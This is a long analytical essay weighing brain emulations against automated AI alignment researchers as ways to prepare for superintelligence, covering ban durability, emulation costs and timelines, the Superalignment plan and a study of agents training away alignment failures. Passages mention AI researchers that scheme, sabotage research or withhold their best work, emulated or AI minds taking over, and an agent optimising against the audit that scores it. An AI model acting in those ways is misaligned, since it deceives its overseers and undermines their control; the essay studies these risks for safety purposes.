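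A ban with a constant risk of failure can't be permanent. If the risk is 0.1% a year, the ban has a 90% chance of lasting a century, a 37% chance of lasting a thousand years, and less than a one in twenty thousand chance of lasting ten thousand years. Emulations running at a thousand times human speed would experience ten thousand years in a decade.

The ban could in principle last forever, but only if each century were a good deal safer than the one before. If the 0.1% yearly risk halved every century, the yearly risks would add up to about 0.2 over all future centuries, and the chance that the ban never failed would be e⁻⁰·², or about 82%.

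A ban on building superintelligence might become easier to enforce over time. Hanson argues in the *Introduction* that useful innovation must eventually dwindle to almost nothing, since a million more years of growth at the last century's rate would multiply the economy by 10³⁰⁰⁰. Once invention had nearly stopped, enforcers would no longer have to worry about new ways of hiding a project. But by then everybody might know how to build a superintelligence, and the ban would depend entirely on denying everyone the chance.

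Hanson is doubtful about global controls in general. He concludes that stopping evolution from shaping our descendants would require forceful worldwide control of almost all reproduction, because half-hearted controls "invite and select for defectors who can evade them". A ban on AI would have the same weakness. A clan that secretly used AI would grow richer than its honest rivals and could afford more copies, so cheating would become more common unless the police caught nearly all of it.

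Space colonization would make a permanent ban even harder to maintain. Colonies in distant galaxies would wait a billion years for a reply to a message, so each would have to enforce the ban by itself. If ten colonies each had an independent 82% chance of keeping it forever, the chance that all of them did would be 14%.

A civilization that never built AI from scratch would also give up minds that, as Eth argues, could probably become more capable than emulations. It would have to deal with war, disease and dangerous inventions using human-like minds alone, and its people would be stuck with brains that use far more energy and computing power than a mind needs.

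How serious this loss would be depends on what makes a future good. Hanson doubts that minds like ours could gain unlimited value from ever more detailed virtual worlds. If he is right, emulations who live as long as they like in great comfort may already have most of what AI could give them. Someone who thinks a future is better the more happy lives it contains will see a much bigger loss, because the same energy could support hundreds of times as many lives if minds were more efficient.

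Let v be the share of a successful AI transition's value that a world without AI would keep. A permanent ban is better than a transition with risk S only when v is greater than 1 − S. If the risk is 25%, the ban has to preserve more than three-quarters of the value. If the ban preserved only half, even a 40% risk would be worth taking. A permanent ban that preserved very little would itself count as an existential catastrophe.

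Given these numbers, a sensible society would probably lift its ban once it had learned to build AI safely. Such a ban gives society time to prepare, which lowers S, but doesn't change q. The bans most likely to last forever are those that nobody can reconsider. Many of those would exist under tyrannies, which count as failures of the emulation transition, so permanent bans should add only a little to q. The main exception is a world that correctly concludes that nobody can ever make superintelligence safe.

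### Superintelligence by small steps

Emulations could also become superintelligent without anybody designing a new mind. A comment under *Alexander on Age of Em* explains why businesses might pay for the early steps. If an altered emulation does the same work with 10% less computing, an employer has no reason to refuse it. The researchers who found the alteration could charge 5% of the emulation's wages, and would collect that share across a whole industry until somebody found a better alteration. After 22 successive savings of 10%, a worker would need less than a tenth of the original computing.

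The first changes would probably resemble the effects of drugs. Engineers might strengthen concentration or weaken sexual desire, and Alexander expected them to weaken desire almost as soon as emulations existed. Later they could remove whatever a job didn't use, such as most of the visual system of a worker who handles only text. Salamon and Shulman cite Bostrom's essay *The Future of Human Evolution*, about a world where people can engineer job skills separately from the traits that have always come with them. Alexander thought competition would leave emulations "effectively inhuman", with no more inner life than a car.

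Other changes would add abilities. In *A Post-Em-Era Hint*, Hanson notes that a pair of inventions in calculation and communication appeared around the middle of each past era, such as mathematics and writing among farmers. He guesses that emulations might discover a language for describing brain states, which would let them share thoughts directly and use extra hardware to help them think. He calls this a crude speculation. But if it happened, the extra hardware could do more and more of the thinking, until the copied brain was a small part of a much more powerful mind.

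Hanson doubts that this process would go far in the early emulation era. He argues that people understand the brain too poorly to reorganise it and would be limited to a modest set of tweaks. He also thinks Alexander underrates what the seemingly idle parts of a mind do. Workers who take breaks get more done, a wandering mind notices hidden problems, and love helps people form useful relationships. These habits survived because they once helped our ancestors compete, so repairing and reusing them would make more sense than throwing them out.

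This is a good argument against stripping a mind down in the first few months. It gets weaker as the emulation era goes on, and Hanson offers no "long term assurances". The many subjective centuries that make the era worth studying would also give researchers time to learn what each part of the brain does and how to replace it.

Hanson thinks AI is hard to build from scratch because intelligence consists of countless small tricks. On this view, a working brain is the only place where all of those tricks already exist, and improving an emulated brain may be easier than rediscovering them. Someone who accepts his view should therefore expect fewer superintelligences to be designed from scratch and more to begin as emulations of people.

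A world that took this route would never have a second transition in the strict sense, because its superintelligence would descend from particular human brains. But it would still have gone from minds of human ability to far more capable minds, and its future would depend on what those minds cared about. The danger would come from value drift rather than a badly aligned design.

A superintelligence designed from scratch tends to have either the goals its makers intended or goals that leave no room for people. An edited emulation is more likely to fall between these extremes. It might, for example, keep its curiosity and ambition but lose most of its sympathy.

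A transition that trades a lower risk of catastrophe for more middling outcomes isn't necessarily better on average. Suppose a de novo transition has a 75% chance of complete success and a 25% chance of catastrophe, so it preserves 75% of the future's value on average. Suppose also that gradual self-editing has a 30% chance of complete success and a 10% chance of catastrophe, and otherwise preserves half the value. Gradual self-editing is less likely to end in catastrophe, but it preserves only 60% of the value on average. To match the de novo transition, its middling outcomes would have to preserve 75% of the value instead of half.

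Gradual change would also be easy to miss. Nobody would have to decide whether to switch on a superintelligence, and a law against building AI might not cover a worker who was still one-tenth human. Emulations would have one safeguard that AI built from scratch lacks. Hanson expects them to be able to afford to save a copy of themselves every five subjective minutes, so examiners could restart an unedited original and ask whether it approved of what its successor had become. However, the original might not understand its successor well enough to judge, and the successor might not want to know what the original thought.

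For this reason, the gradual route shouldn't count towards q as if it were safe. Suppose 30% of the emulation worlds that survive their first transition take it, and the rest face a 25% risk from de novo AI. If the 30% were safe, the average later loss would be 17.5%. If they instead lose 40% of their future's value to value drift, as in the example, the average loss is 29.5%, which is worse than the 25% if every world had faced de novo AI. If careful editing limited the loss from drift to 10%, the average would be 20.5%.

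## Can emulations arrive before advanced AI, and what would trying cost?

Emulations can prepare for superintelligence only if somebody builds them before it arrives. Nobody has yet emulated any animal's whole brain, not even a worm's. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) estimates that fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on the problem, and probably no more than 5,000 if we include related work in neuroscience, hardware and software.

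### What a wiring diagram leaves out

In 1986 researchers published the first connectome, a complete wiring diagram of a nervous system. They mapped the worm *C. elegans*, which has about 300 neurons, at a cost of about $16,500 per neuron. The cost per neuron has fallen to about $100 in recent work on zebrafish larvae. Schons, in *Building Brains on a Computer* (2026), counts nine more worms and two fruit flies with complete connectomes.

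No one has built a working emulation of the worm *C. elegans*, forty years after its connectome became the first to be mapped. A connectome shows how many connections run from one neuron to another, but not how strong each connection is, how long a signal takes to cross it, or how each neuron responds to the current it receives (Mineault, 2026, *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*).

To find those values, researchers have to record living neurons. The best recordings cover about half of a worm's neurons when it is held still and less than a third when it can crawl, because its body twists into shapes that tracking software can't follow. The most advanced worm simulation, BAAIWorm, can move in basic ways, but it can't learn because its connections never change, and it isn't a model of any particular worm.

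Researchers have had more success with the fruit fly. In 2024 a team at Berkeley modelled all of its roughly 140,000 neurons. According to Mineault, the team gave every neuron the same properties and set the strength of each connection to its number of synapses times a single constant, which they tuned by trial and error. When they stimulated the simulated sugar-sensing neurons, the model reproduced the fly's feeding response, and its activity matched recordings from real flies reasonably well.

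Such a crude model probably worked because an insect's behaviour depends heavily on its wiring, which varies little from fly to fly. Learning matters much more in the mammalian cortex, so the fly model's success is weaker evidence that a similar model would work for a human brain.

### A fly in a virtual body

Early in 2026, the startup Eon Systems released a video of a simulated fly that follows a taste towards slices of banana and stops to clean virtual dust off its antennae before eating. The company claimed to have connected a complete emulation of a fly's brain to a virtual body, according to The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly*.

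Eon Systems' technical account, *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026), is more modest. The team combined the Berkeley brain model with existing models of the fly's visual system and body. Every 15 milliseconds, the software passes what the body senses to the brain model, reads the activity of a few neurons that carry commands to the body, and moves the body accordingly.

A real fly has more than a thousand of these command neurons, but in the simulation a few of them set the fly's speed and direction. Separate software, trained to imitate real flies, moves the legs. The team chose by hand how strongly each neuron affects the body. Eon Systems calls the fly's vision "decorative" because it barely influences its behavior. The model also largely leaves out learning and hormones.

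The fly model is a promising simulation with some emulated parts. Sandberg and Bostrom's definition requires an emulation to follow the same internal rule as the original. The walking does not meet this definition because trained software, rather than a copy of the fly's nerves, moves the legs. The feeding and grooming circuits come closer because activity spreads through them along the real wiring, though the neurons are highly simplified.

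A fuller map released later in the year covers more than 166,000 neurons in a male fly, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google maps entire brain and central nervous system*. It includes the nerve cord, the fly's equivalent of a spinal cord. Programmers soon used the map to play video games, but the simulated fly that played the rhythm game Beat Saber had learned only one track and made little use of visual input. Other projects trained so much extra software that the connectome hardly mattered. Mineault concludes that nobody has uploaded a fly, and that getting an intact connectome to turn sensation into movement is still a research problem.

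### When could a human brain follow?

Schons, who led the project behind the 2025 report, describes his dates for larger brains as optimistic. Each depends on success with a smaller brain first.

| Brain | Neurons | Date | Cost | How far off the estimate could be |
|---|---:|---|---:|---|
| Fruit fly or larval fish | Under a million | 3 to 8 years from now | About $100 million | Not given |
| Mouse | 70 million | 2030s | About $1 billion | Ten times the cost, 10 more years |
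| Human | 86 billion | Late 2040s | Tens of billions | Ten times the cost, 20 to 50 more years |

At the far end of his range, the first human emulation would arrive in the late 2090s.

Schons thought the idea absurd in 2023, when the Wellcome Trust estimated that mapping a mouse brain could take 17 years and that checking the results for errors by hand would cost $7–21 billion. He now thinks a mouse map might take five years and cost about $100 million. Researchers can expand brain tissue to twenty times its size, making synapses visible under cheaper microscopes, and label each neuron with its own mixture of coloured proteins. PATHFINDER, an AI tool from Google, reduces human checking about eightyfold.

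These advances mostly help with mapping. Researchers still can't record every neuron in a mammal's brain, and Schons doesn't expect that to change soon. They would have to infer how neurons behave from their structure and chemistry, a method he calls speculative. Just mapping a human brain would cost about $100 billion at today's equipment prices, so his figure of tens of billions for an emulation depends on prices continuing to fall.

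Schons also expects the first emulations to be generic, because researchers will have to combine data from many brains. This is a serious problem for the safety argument, which relies on choosing a trustworthy person and copying their motives. A generic brain has no life history from which to judge its character. Schons took up the subject mainly in the hope of making AI safer, but he is now less sure that emulation would help and gives more weight to its value for medicine and neuroscience.

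### davidad's plan for uploads before 2040

*Does davidad's uploading moonshot work?* describes a more ambitious plan that assumes unlimited money. Researchers would slice up a human brain, expand the tissue and photograph all of it. They would also grow organoids (small clumps of living human brain tissue), record their activity, and then slice and scan them. A machine-learning system would use the recordings and scans to learn to predict how neurons behave from how they look.

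Davidad argues that a scan needs to capture a brain's membranes and synapses, but not the genes or most of the machinery inside each cell. He reasons that people react quickly, so single neurons must react faster still. Chemicals spread too slowly to carry such signals much further than the gap at a synapse, so the rest of the signalling must be electrical, and in living tissue voltages exist only across membranes.

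This argument works best for quick reactions. Commenters objected that people care more about thinking that takes minutes or longer, and that learning often takes hours. In *C. elegans*, some learning happens through chemical changes inside single neurons, which a scan of the membranes might miss.

Davidad thought the most likely obstacle was the proteins in the membranes, which determine how a neuron responds to its inputs. There may be dozens of importantly different kinds, and researchers would have to measure how much of each kind is in each place. He was about 70% confident that this would be a blocker. He put the chance at about 30% for glia, the brain's other main type of cell, which may do some slow computing. Another participant worried more about the research process. If a simulation disagreed with the living tissue, the fault could be in the recording, the scan or the model, and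 researchers might adjust numbers endlessly without finding it. Davidad shared this concern but thought experiments on organoids could help.

The dialogue also includes a calculation of the cost:

1. The human brain and spinal cord have a volume of about 1,400 cubic centimetres. Expanding them elevenfold in each direction gives about 1.9 cubic metres.
2. A microscope can scan about 10⁻¹⁴ cubic metres a second, so the job takes about 1.9 × 10¹⁴ seconds of microscope time.
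3. Ten years is about 3 × 10⁸ seconds, so finishing in a decade takes about 600,000 microscopes.
4. At $200,000 each, they cost about $120 billion.

X-rays from particle accelerators could do the scanning for about $3 billion, using 300 beamlines for ten years, but they can't distinguish many kinds of protein. This cheaper method would work only if researchers could infer which proteins a neuron has from its shape, and they would need the slower microscopes to find out whether they can.

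Microscopy has improved since then. The 2023 calculation implies six million microscope-years. The 2026 memo on how many chips an emulation needs puts the figure at about 900,000 microscope-years with the best current method, or 16,000 if engineers could combine that method with faster optics, which nobody has yet done at the necessary resolution. Even with a cheap scan, researchers still wouldn't know how the brain's connections change with experience.

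### A year behind human-level AI

The memo predicts human-level AI within twenty years, and probably within five to ten. Schons's optimistic date for a human emulation is more than twenty years away.

AI could then help to build emulations. The memo considers what would happen if human-level AI arrived tomorrow and progressed far enough to do all the intellectual work. Three slow jobs would remain, and they would have to happen largely in order:

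- **Learning how neurons change.** This would take 3 to 12 months, because lab-grown neurons need one to three months to mature before each round of experiments.
- **Testing on a mouse.** Researchers would scan a mouse, run the emulation and compare its behaviour with a real animal's. This would take 2 to 4 months if they needed only one or two attempts.
- **Scanning a person.** This would take another 2 to 4 months.

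These add up to between 7 and 20 months. The memo gives about six months as a very optimistic total and says the work could easily take more than a year. Researchers couldn't safely skip the mouse, because the scan destroys the brain. If they later found they hadn't recorded some important protein, they couldn't scan that brain again.

To scan the brain, technicians would cut it into about 1.2 million cubes, each a millimetre across. Each cube would need four or five days of treatment and scanning, most of it spent waiting for gels to set and chemicals to soak in. Processing more cubes at once would shorten the scan, but finishing in a year would already require about 16,000 microscopes and a few thousand workers, and finishing in three months would require about 64,000 microscopes.

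If AI made simulations much cheaper, they might replace most of the experiments on neurons. The memo's author is more doubtful about faster scanning. The information is spread through the whole brain in features about 15 nanometres across, and no known method could read petabytes of it from a living person without damaging the tissue. That is a good reason not to expect an easy shortcut, but the author admits to not having tried very hard to think of alternatives, and a superintelligence might do better.

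Human-level AI would therefore probably exist before the first human emulation. Emulations could still arrive before superintelligence, but only if AI stayed near human level while people built them.

### Harmful until it works

Trying to speed up emulation could also make AI more dangerous. An essay arguing that emulation research does more harm than good makes this case. It says a faithful emulation would probably be worth the risks, since it would give humanity a powerful mind with human values, but objects to the research that would have to come first.

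Some parts of the brain will be much harder to emulate than others, so researchers will understand some of them long before they can copy a person. They might have an accurate model of one type of neuron, or know how one region learns, before they can emulate the rest. A partial emulation could be useful to someone building AI even if it couldn't talk or think.

The essay's central argument is a dilemma about partial emulations. If they are not powerful, the research is still far from its goal. If they are powerful, AI developers, who have more money and more experience turning ideas into working systems, will probably use them first. Only a complete emulation brings the hoped-for benefit, so the research does harm until it fully succeeds. The author thinks a given project is much more likely to get between 5% and 95% of the way than to finish.

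Suppose a project has a 2% chance of producing a faithful emulation and a 20% chance of producing only a partial one that AI developers can use. For the project to reduce risk overall, a faithful emulation would have to reduce risk by more than ten times as much as a partial one increases it.

The essay discusses three ways to avoid the problem. A secret project might keep its partial results from AI developers, but it would have to stay secret through many years of difficult work. Researchers might copy the brain without trying to understand it, but they would still need models of small parts to test their methods, and anyone who could copy a whole brain could copy a piece of one. They might also leave out the slow processes behind learning, but an emulation that was accurate for only a minute would be about as useful as existing language models.

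Researchers might also use machine learning to fill in what they couldn't measure. The essay argues that it is easier to train a system to be competent than to make its internal workings match a person's. The result might behave like a human for half a minute, then diverge as its artificial learning rules took effect. The more gaps researchers filled this way, the less reason they would have to trust the result. They would also have shown AI developers how to turn brain data into a capable machine.

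This argument is strongest for research on how the brain learns, since current AI might benefit from a better learning method and an emulation needs one. It assumes that brain mechanisms would be useful to AI developers, who have done very well without them so far. The author answers that AI has borrowed little from neuroscience because neuroscience hasn't got very far, and mentions Flourish, a company with $500 million in funding, where one neuroscientist hopes to discover the brain's "core algorithm". The funding shows that some investors expect brain research to help AI, but they could be wrong.

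### Replies to the harm argument

One reply is that some emulation research is much safer than the rest. Steven Byrnes, who works on AI safety, argued in 2023 that connectomics, which maps how a brain's neurons connect, helps reduce AI risk. Researchers can make such a map without working out how the brain learns. The essay's author finds this somewhat plausible, but suspects that any research that brings a powerful emulation closer will produce dangerous knowledge along the way.

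The fly maps support Byrnes a little. Anyone can use them, and the game-playing projects had to add their own training to get much out of the wiring. But the makers of a language model have little to learn from a fly, and they might learn more from a map of a human brain. The exception also creates a problem for supporters of emulation. Wiring maps may be safe because they leave out so much of how the brain works, and researchers most need to discover those missing parts.

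The 2026 memo replies that the effect on AI would be tiny. It puts annual spending on the relevant parts of neuroscience at $1–2 billion, so a $100 million investment in emulation would be about 7% of a year's work. If neuroscience contributes about 3% of AI progress, the investment would bring AI forward by 7% of 3% of a year, or about 0.8 days. The memo's range is 0.2 to 4 days.

The 3% is meant to be generous, since most of the important ideas in modern AI came from mathematics and engineering, and the author's single most likely figure for neuroscience's contribution is zero. The memo also considers a 20% chance per decade that neuroscience supplies a missing idea and speeds up AI by five years. That would raise its contribution to 10% on average, and the four-day estimate uses this figure.

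These replies are compatible with much of the essay. A small investment that makes little progress towards emulation will also do little for AI. The essay warns about projects that come close to success, and an average over the past can't show how useful their results would be. The estimate of a day is therefore reassuring about spending $100 million, but much less reassuring about spending the tens of billions that a human emulation might cost.

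### Building emulations during a moratorium

If developers keep improving AI, emulations are unlikely to matter. They would arrive after human-level AI, cost far more to run and do most work less well. The memo's author sees a use for them only if governments recognise that further AI progress is too dangerous and agree on a worldwide moratorium. Researchers could then build emulations during the pause, perhaps with help from AI systems that already existed, and use them to prepare for superintelligence.

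The length of the pause would depend on when it started. If it began before AI could do much of the research, people would have to build emulations largely by themselves, which Schons's dates suggest would take two decades or more. Waiting until after human-level AI might cut the work to a year or two, but the pause would be harder to enforce, because the world would be full of capable AI systems that anyone who broke the agreement could use to build better ones.

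There would also be very few emulations at first. Under the memo's forecast for AI chips in 2027, 1% of the world's supply could run about 50 emulations, and the whole supply could run 5,000. Fifty trusted researchers running at up to five times human speed might be valuable during a long pause, but they couldn't do most of the world's work. A moratorium of a year or two would produce the equivalent of a small research institute rather than Hanson's economy. Human institutions would still have to handle the arrival of superintelligence, with some help from emulations.

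A moratorium would weaken the argument about partial emulations, because law-abiding AI companies couldn't use them to build stronger systems. Partial emulations would still be useful to anyone running a secret project. If the moratorium later collapsed, every company could use whatever the emulation researchers had learned by then.

### What $100 million would buy

The memo estimates what an investment in emulation would achieve if donors made it before human-level AI arrived. The calculation has four steps.

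Suppose human-level AI is ten years away and the whole field spends $600 million in the meantime. The memo's guess is that this work would shorten the later, AI-assisted project by two months. A donor who gave $100 million of that total would account for about 15% of the gain, or 0.3 months. The gain is small because AI would quickly redo most of the earlier research, and because the slowest step, learning how neurons change, is also the hardest to finish in advance.

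**The chance that the time matters.** This number comes from the moratorium model described earlier. If h is the moratorium's chance of collapsing in any month, T the months needed to build an emulation and Δ the months saved, the chance that a small saving makes the difference is about

hΔe⁻ʰᵀ

This is largest when h is 1/T. If T is 12 months and Δ is 0.3, the maximum is about 0.9%. The moratorium is unlikely to have exactly the most favourable lifespan, so the memo uses 0.3%.

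The memo gives a 10% chance that emulations would be useful in principle, meaning that copies of trusted people could improve safety in a way nothing cheaper could. If so, it gives a 10% chance that international politics would allow a moratorium. The overall chance of the scenario is therefore 1%.

If both conditions hold, the memo assumes that having emulations before the moratorium ends would lower existential risk by 10 percentage points, an estimate its author thinks is generous.

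Multiplying 0.3%, 1% and 10 percentage points gives a reduction of 0.0003 percentage points for $100 million, or about 0.3 basis points (hundredths of a percentage point) per billion dollars. The memo gives 1.5 basis points per billion for a $10 million investment, which might be worthwhile, and 0.05 for a $1 billion investment, because a small field can't make good use of so much money.

Apart from the arithmetic, nearly everything here is a guess. A supporter of emulation could dispute several of the numbers, as the table shows.

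| Change to the memo's inputs | Basis points per billion dollars |
|---|---:|
| No change | 0.3 |
| The moratorium's lifespan is the most favourable one (0.9%) | 0.9 |
| $100 million saves 3 months instead of 0.3 | 3 |
| Emulations have a 50% chance of being useful | 1.5 |
| A moratorium has a 30% chance | 0.9 |
| All four changes | About 140 |

The time saved is the most disputable input. Almost nobody is working on how neurons change over hours and days, so early experiments might show which measurements matter and spare AI several slow rounds of trial and error. According to the memo, however, the most useful work may be impossible without AI that is nearly good enough to do it alone. A supporter would also object that the 10% chance that emulations are useful is too low. That number reflects the author's view that people can inspect and train AI systems more thoroughly than they can an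 emulated brain, and someone who trusts AI less would choose a higher one. The estimate also covers only the risk during the arrival of advanced AI, so it leaves out medical uses and any part emulations might play later.

The estimate also omits the effect of bringing AI forward by 0.8 days, which the memo treats as negligible, but the estimated benefit is tiny too. If delaying AI by a year would lower existential risk by more than about 0.14 percentage points, losing 0.8 days would cancel out the investment's benefit. Many people who want a moratorium presumably think a year's delay would lower the risk by more than that. With all four of the supporter's changes, a year's delay would have to lower the risk by more than 60 percentage points to cancel the benefit. But if the money speeds up brain research ten times as much as the memo assumes, it may also bring AI forward by eight days, which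 would reduce that threshold to about 6 points.

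## Do plans for AI alignment researchers rest on the same reasoning?

AI of about human level will probably exist before anyone emulates a human brain, and some developers hope to give it the job that Salamon and Shulman had in mind for emulations. They want to build an AI alignment researcher, a system that does alignment research about as well as the best humans, and run many copies of it before anyone builds superintelligence. Both plans rely on trusted minds of roughly human ability, which people can copy and run fast, to prepare for superintelligence. The plans differ mainly in the reasons for trusting those minds.

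### From platform to Superalignment

Salamon and Shulman presented emulation as a "platform" for developing other technology, including safe AI. They also briefly raised the possibility that a partly controlled AI could build emulations, which would then build more sophisticated AI.

Twelve years after their talk, OpenAI announced a similar plan in *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), using AI instead of brain emulations. A new team under Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike would build "a roughly human-level automated alignment researcher", then use vast amounts of computing power to scale up its work and align superintelligence step by step. OpenAI gave the team four years and promised it 20% of the computing power the company had already secured.

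Much of the plan aimed to make the first such researcher trustworthy. AI systems would help people judge work they couldn't easily judge alone, and the team would study how a model behaves on tasks people can't check after training on tasks they can. The team would also automate the search for bad behaviour and for problems in the model's internal workings, and deliberately train some misaligned models to test whether its methods caught them. Supporters of emulation hope to avoid much of this work, because a faithful copy of a decent person should already have decent motives.

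In *Does davidad's uploading moonshot work?*, the organiser says uploading would "simply" run alignment researchers faster instead of making them more productive. The organiser considers this similar to Superalignment, with the "key exception" that an upload might come with a better guarantee of alignment than a language model. Developers can copy, save and restart either kind of mind, so the case for preferring emulations depends heavily on that guarantee.

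OpenAI disbanded the Superalignment team in May 2024, less than a year after starting it, when Sutskever and Leike had resigned, according to Quartz. Half a dozen people familiar with the team's work told Fortune (2024) that OpenAI never gave it the promised computing power. One said the company hadn't made clear whether the promise meant 20% in each of the four years or 5% a year. When he left, Leike said safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Another Fortune (2024) article lists later departures. One of those who left, Jan Hendrik Kirchner, went on to work on automated alignment research at Anthropic.

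None of this shows whether the technical plan would have worked. But the plan needs a company to keep using computing power for safety when the same chips could be improving its products. A company that owned emulations would face the same temptation to put its products first.

OpenAI still aims to build an automated AI researcher, now by March 2028, and its *Research acceleration* (2026) notes that this researcher "can also be an automated safety or alignment researcher". Alignment was the sole purpose of the automated researcher OpenAI planned in 2023, but it is now one intended use alongside making AI more capable.

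### Milestones short of a solution

Joseph Carlsmith examined this kind of plan in a series of essays in 2025. In his simple model, each developer has a capability frontier (the most powerful AI it has built so far) and a safety range (the most powerful AI it could build safely). The aim is to keep the frontier inside the range. Developers can do that by making progress on safety, getting better at judging risk, or holding back from building more powerful AI.

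Carlsmith uses the word "waystation" for an intermediate milestone that would make the rest of the problem much easier. His examples include a worldwide pause, a safe AI alignment researcher, and "enhanced human labor", which covers emulation and biological ways of making people more capable, as long as they leave human motives intact. As he understands it, MIRI's leaders favour a pause first, then enhanced humans who would work out alignment.

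Carlsmith's *Can we safely automate alignment research?* concentrates on the AI researcher. He calls the goal an "alignment MVP", borrowing a phrase from Leike. MVP stands for minimum viable product, the simplest version of a product that is good enough to use. An alignment MVP is an AI that can safely do all the thinking in alignment research at least as well as the top human experts. People might still supervise it and check its results.

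He argues that this is a better target than an aligned superintelligence:

1. If humans could build an aligned superintelligence by themselves, they could also build an alignment MVP, which should be no harder.
2. They could then finish the job with the MVP's help, probably faster.
3. If humans could not build an aligned superintelligence by themselves, they might still be able to build an MVP, and the MVP might get them the rest of the way.

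The argument shows that the MVP route is available whenever the direct route is, but a developer may still not know whether its MVP works. A developer that trusted a faulty MVP could be worse off than one that had none. Carlsmith spends much of the essay on this danger. The AI might scheme, sabotaging its research or holding back its best work. Even if it doesn't, people might be unable to tell good alignment research from bad.

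How hard it is to judge the quality of research depends on the kind of research. In what Carlsmith calls "number-go-up" research, people only have to check whether a score improved. In "normal science", they have to judge whether a result is interesting, whether it fits the hypothesis and what it predicts, and humanity has a good record of doing so. In "conceptual research", such as philosophy or futurism, no experiment or proof can settle the question, and people's record is much worse.

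Capability researchers have plenty of benchmark scores to improve. A lot of alignment research is ordinary experimental science, but some of it is conceptual. For example, an experiment can show that a training method makes a small model more honest, but someone still has to decide whether that is evidence about a superintelligence. Carlsmith would automate the experimental work first, then use it to test ways of checking the conceptual work. He is somewhat reassured that nearly every industry that wants to automate skilled work will need better ways to check it, but he worries that these may come too late, after AI has started to improve itself rapidly.

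If humans can't build an alignment MVP, or if even an MVP couldn't solve the problem, Carlsmith thinks humanity could either refrain from building superintelligence or turn to enhanced human labour. Emulation looks useful if the difficulty is trusting AIs to do the research, but less so if the best human-level research isn't good enough, because copies of the best human researchers would fail too. Someone would have to enhance the copies, which would put their values at risk. Carlsmith supports careful work on emulation, including using AI to speed it up, but thinks it unwise to count on it, partly because the world might have to hold AI back for too long before emulation was ready.

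### Copied values and trained values

One participant in *Does davidad's uploading moonshot work?* argues that copying values from a person into an emulation might be more reliable than training them into an AI. A trained network has to extend what it has learned to situations its training didn't cover, and developers can only infer from its past behaviour that it will do so well. If scientists could measure the physical structure that produces a person's thoughts, they could work out the emulation's behaviour from that structure, much as an engineer can calculate how a circuit will respond to a new signal.

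This advantage depends on actually copying the structure. The organiser asked about the shortcut of training a large network to predict brain activity the way language models predict words. The same participant thought that this would be a little better than imitating words, but that the network could still go wrong in unfamiliar situations. Lisa Thiergart worried that the network might be powerful without being aligned.

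Even a perfect copy of a person would be only as safe as a person, and Carlsmith doubts that people are very safe. He thinks we feel comfortable around other people mainly because society limits what any one of them can do. There is little historical evidence that people turn down a chance to take over when they are likely to succeed, and emulations could have many of the same chances to take over as advanced AI. Humans also aren't especially "corrigible", meaning willing to let others correct them or shut them down.

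Carlsmith adds that giving an AI good motives could be easier than creating an emulation that has them, because developers put so much deliberate effort into shaping an AI's motives. They can aim for traits that few people have, such as indifference to being switched off. But they then have to find out whether the training worked, which is the problem that copying a human brain was supposed to avoid.

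Emulations may be no easier to inspect than AI models. An emulation could explain its reasons as a person does, but nobody knows how to read a person's plans from the activity of billions of neurons. Many AI models write out much of their reasoning in words before they answer. This record, called a chain of thought, isn't always complete or accurate, but an emulated brain would have nothing like it.

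### The transition that comes anyway

The plans also differ in how much danger they add. Emulation adds a transition, whereas developers aiming for superintelligence will probably build roughly human-level AI anyway. Carlsmith points out that few people expect humans to build superintelligence directly, without AI first taking over more and more of the capability research.

Suppose again that trusted minds would cut the risk from AI from 30% to 25%. On the emulation path, the extra transition carries a 10% risk of its own, which brings the total to 32.5%, higher than the original 30%. With AI researchers the total falls to 25%, because the original 30% already included the danger of creating AI at that level.

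AI researchers could still increase the risk by giving people false confidence. If their work persuaded a developer to build a system it would otherwise have delayed, and this added more than five percentage points of risk, they would do more harm than good.

More and faster researchers, whether emulations or AIs, would speed up capability work as well as safety work. Refusing to build emulations would leave both at their present speed, but refusing to automate alignment research would not stop companies from automating capability research. Carlsmith thinks the most frightening scenarios are those in which AIs do the capability work while safety still depends on slow and scarce humans. Even people who distrust AIs as researchers therefore have a reason to want some of them working on alignment.

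### Ten failures and 1,601 methods

Developers can already test AI researchers, unlike emulated ones. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) studied ten kinds of bad behaviour, including deception, power seeking and sycophancy (agreeing with a user's false belief). For each, they had five agents running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 work on a small open model for up to 48 hours.

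Each agent read the research literature, proposed a training method and described it in a short paper before seeing any results. It then trained the small model for about 30 minutes on one chip and received a score. The agents could read each other's results and try again. The rules forbade using test data or training the small model to imitate a stronger one.

The score measures how far a method closes the gap between the untrained model and a perfect result. If the untrained model scores b on a test and the trained one scores s, with 1 as the maximum, the method has closed

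(s − b) / (1 − b)

of the gap. A method that raises a score from 40% to 70% has closed half of it. Each failure had three to five tests, and the researchers combined the results by taking their geometric mean, which is zero if any one test shows no improvement. An agent therefore couldn't succeed by doing very well on one test and ignoring the others.

The agents made progress on all ten failures. Their leading methods also improved results on a test the agents never saw, and the gains largely carried over to models up to 4.7 times larger. In almost every case, the chosen method reduced the bad behaviour in Petri audits, in which an AI tool puts the model through hostile conversations.

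Twenty-eight people with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety each spent up to eight hours devising methods for seven of the failures. The best AI method beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct comparison, because the humans submitted their ideas without seeing any results, while the AI's figure was the best of roughly 150 scored attempts. They also found that giving the agents a human idea to start from didn't improve the outcome.

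Each agent cost about $4 an hour to run, excluding the chip used for training, compared with $150 an hour for a human researcher and an estimated $40,000 an hour for an emulation.

Another experiment comes closer to having one generation of AI align a more capable one, as the plan for superintelligence would require. Chen and colleagues asked Claude Sonnet 5 to improve an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly stronger model. Sonnet 5 tried more than 50 solutions in about 60 hours. The best used only about 2,400 training examples and scored 65% on an audit of the ten failures, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released.

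That is impressive, but the two models were close in ability, scoring 156 and 158 on Epoch's index of AI capabilities. The early version had already received some alignment training. The agent was also trying to raise its score on the same kind of audit that produced the 65%. Nobody tested whether the improvement would survive extensive further training on other tasks.

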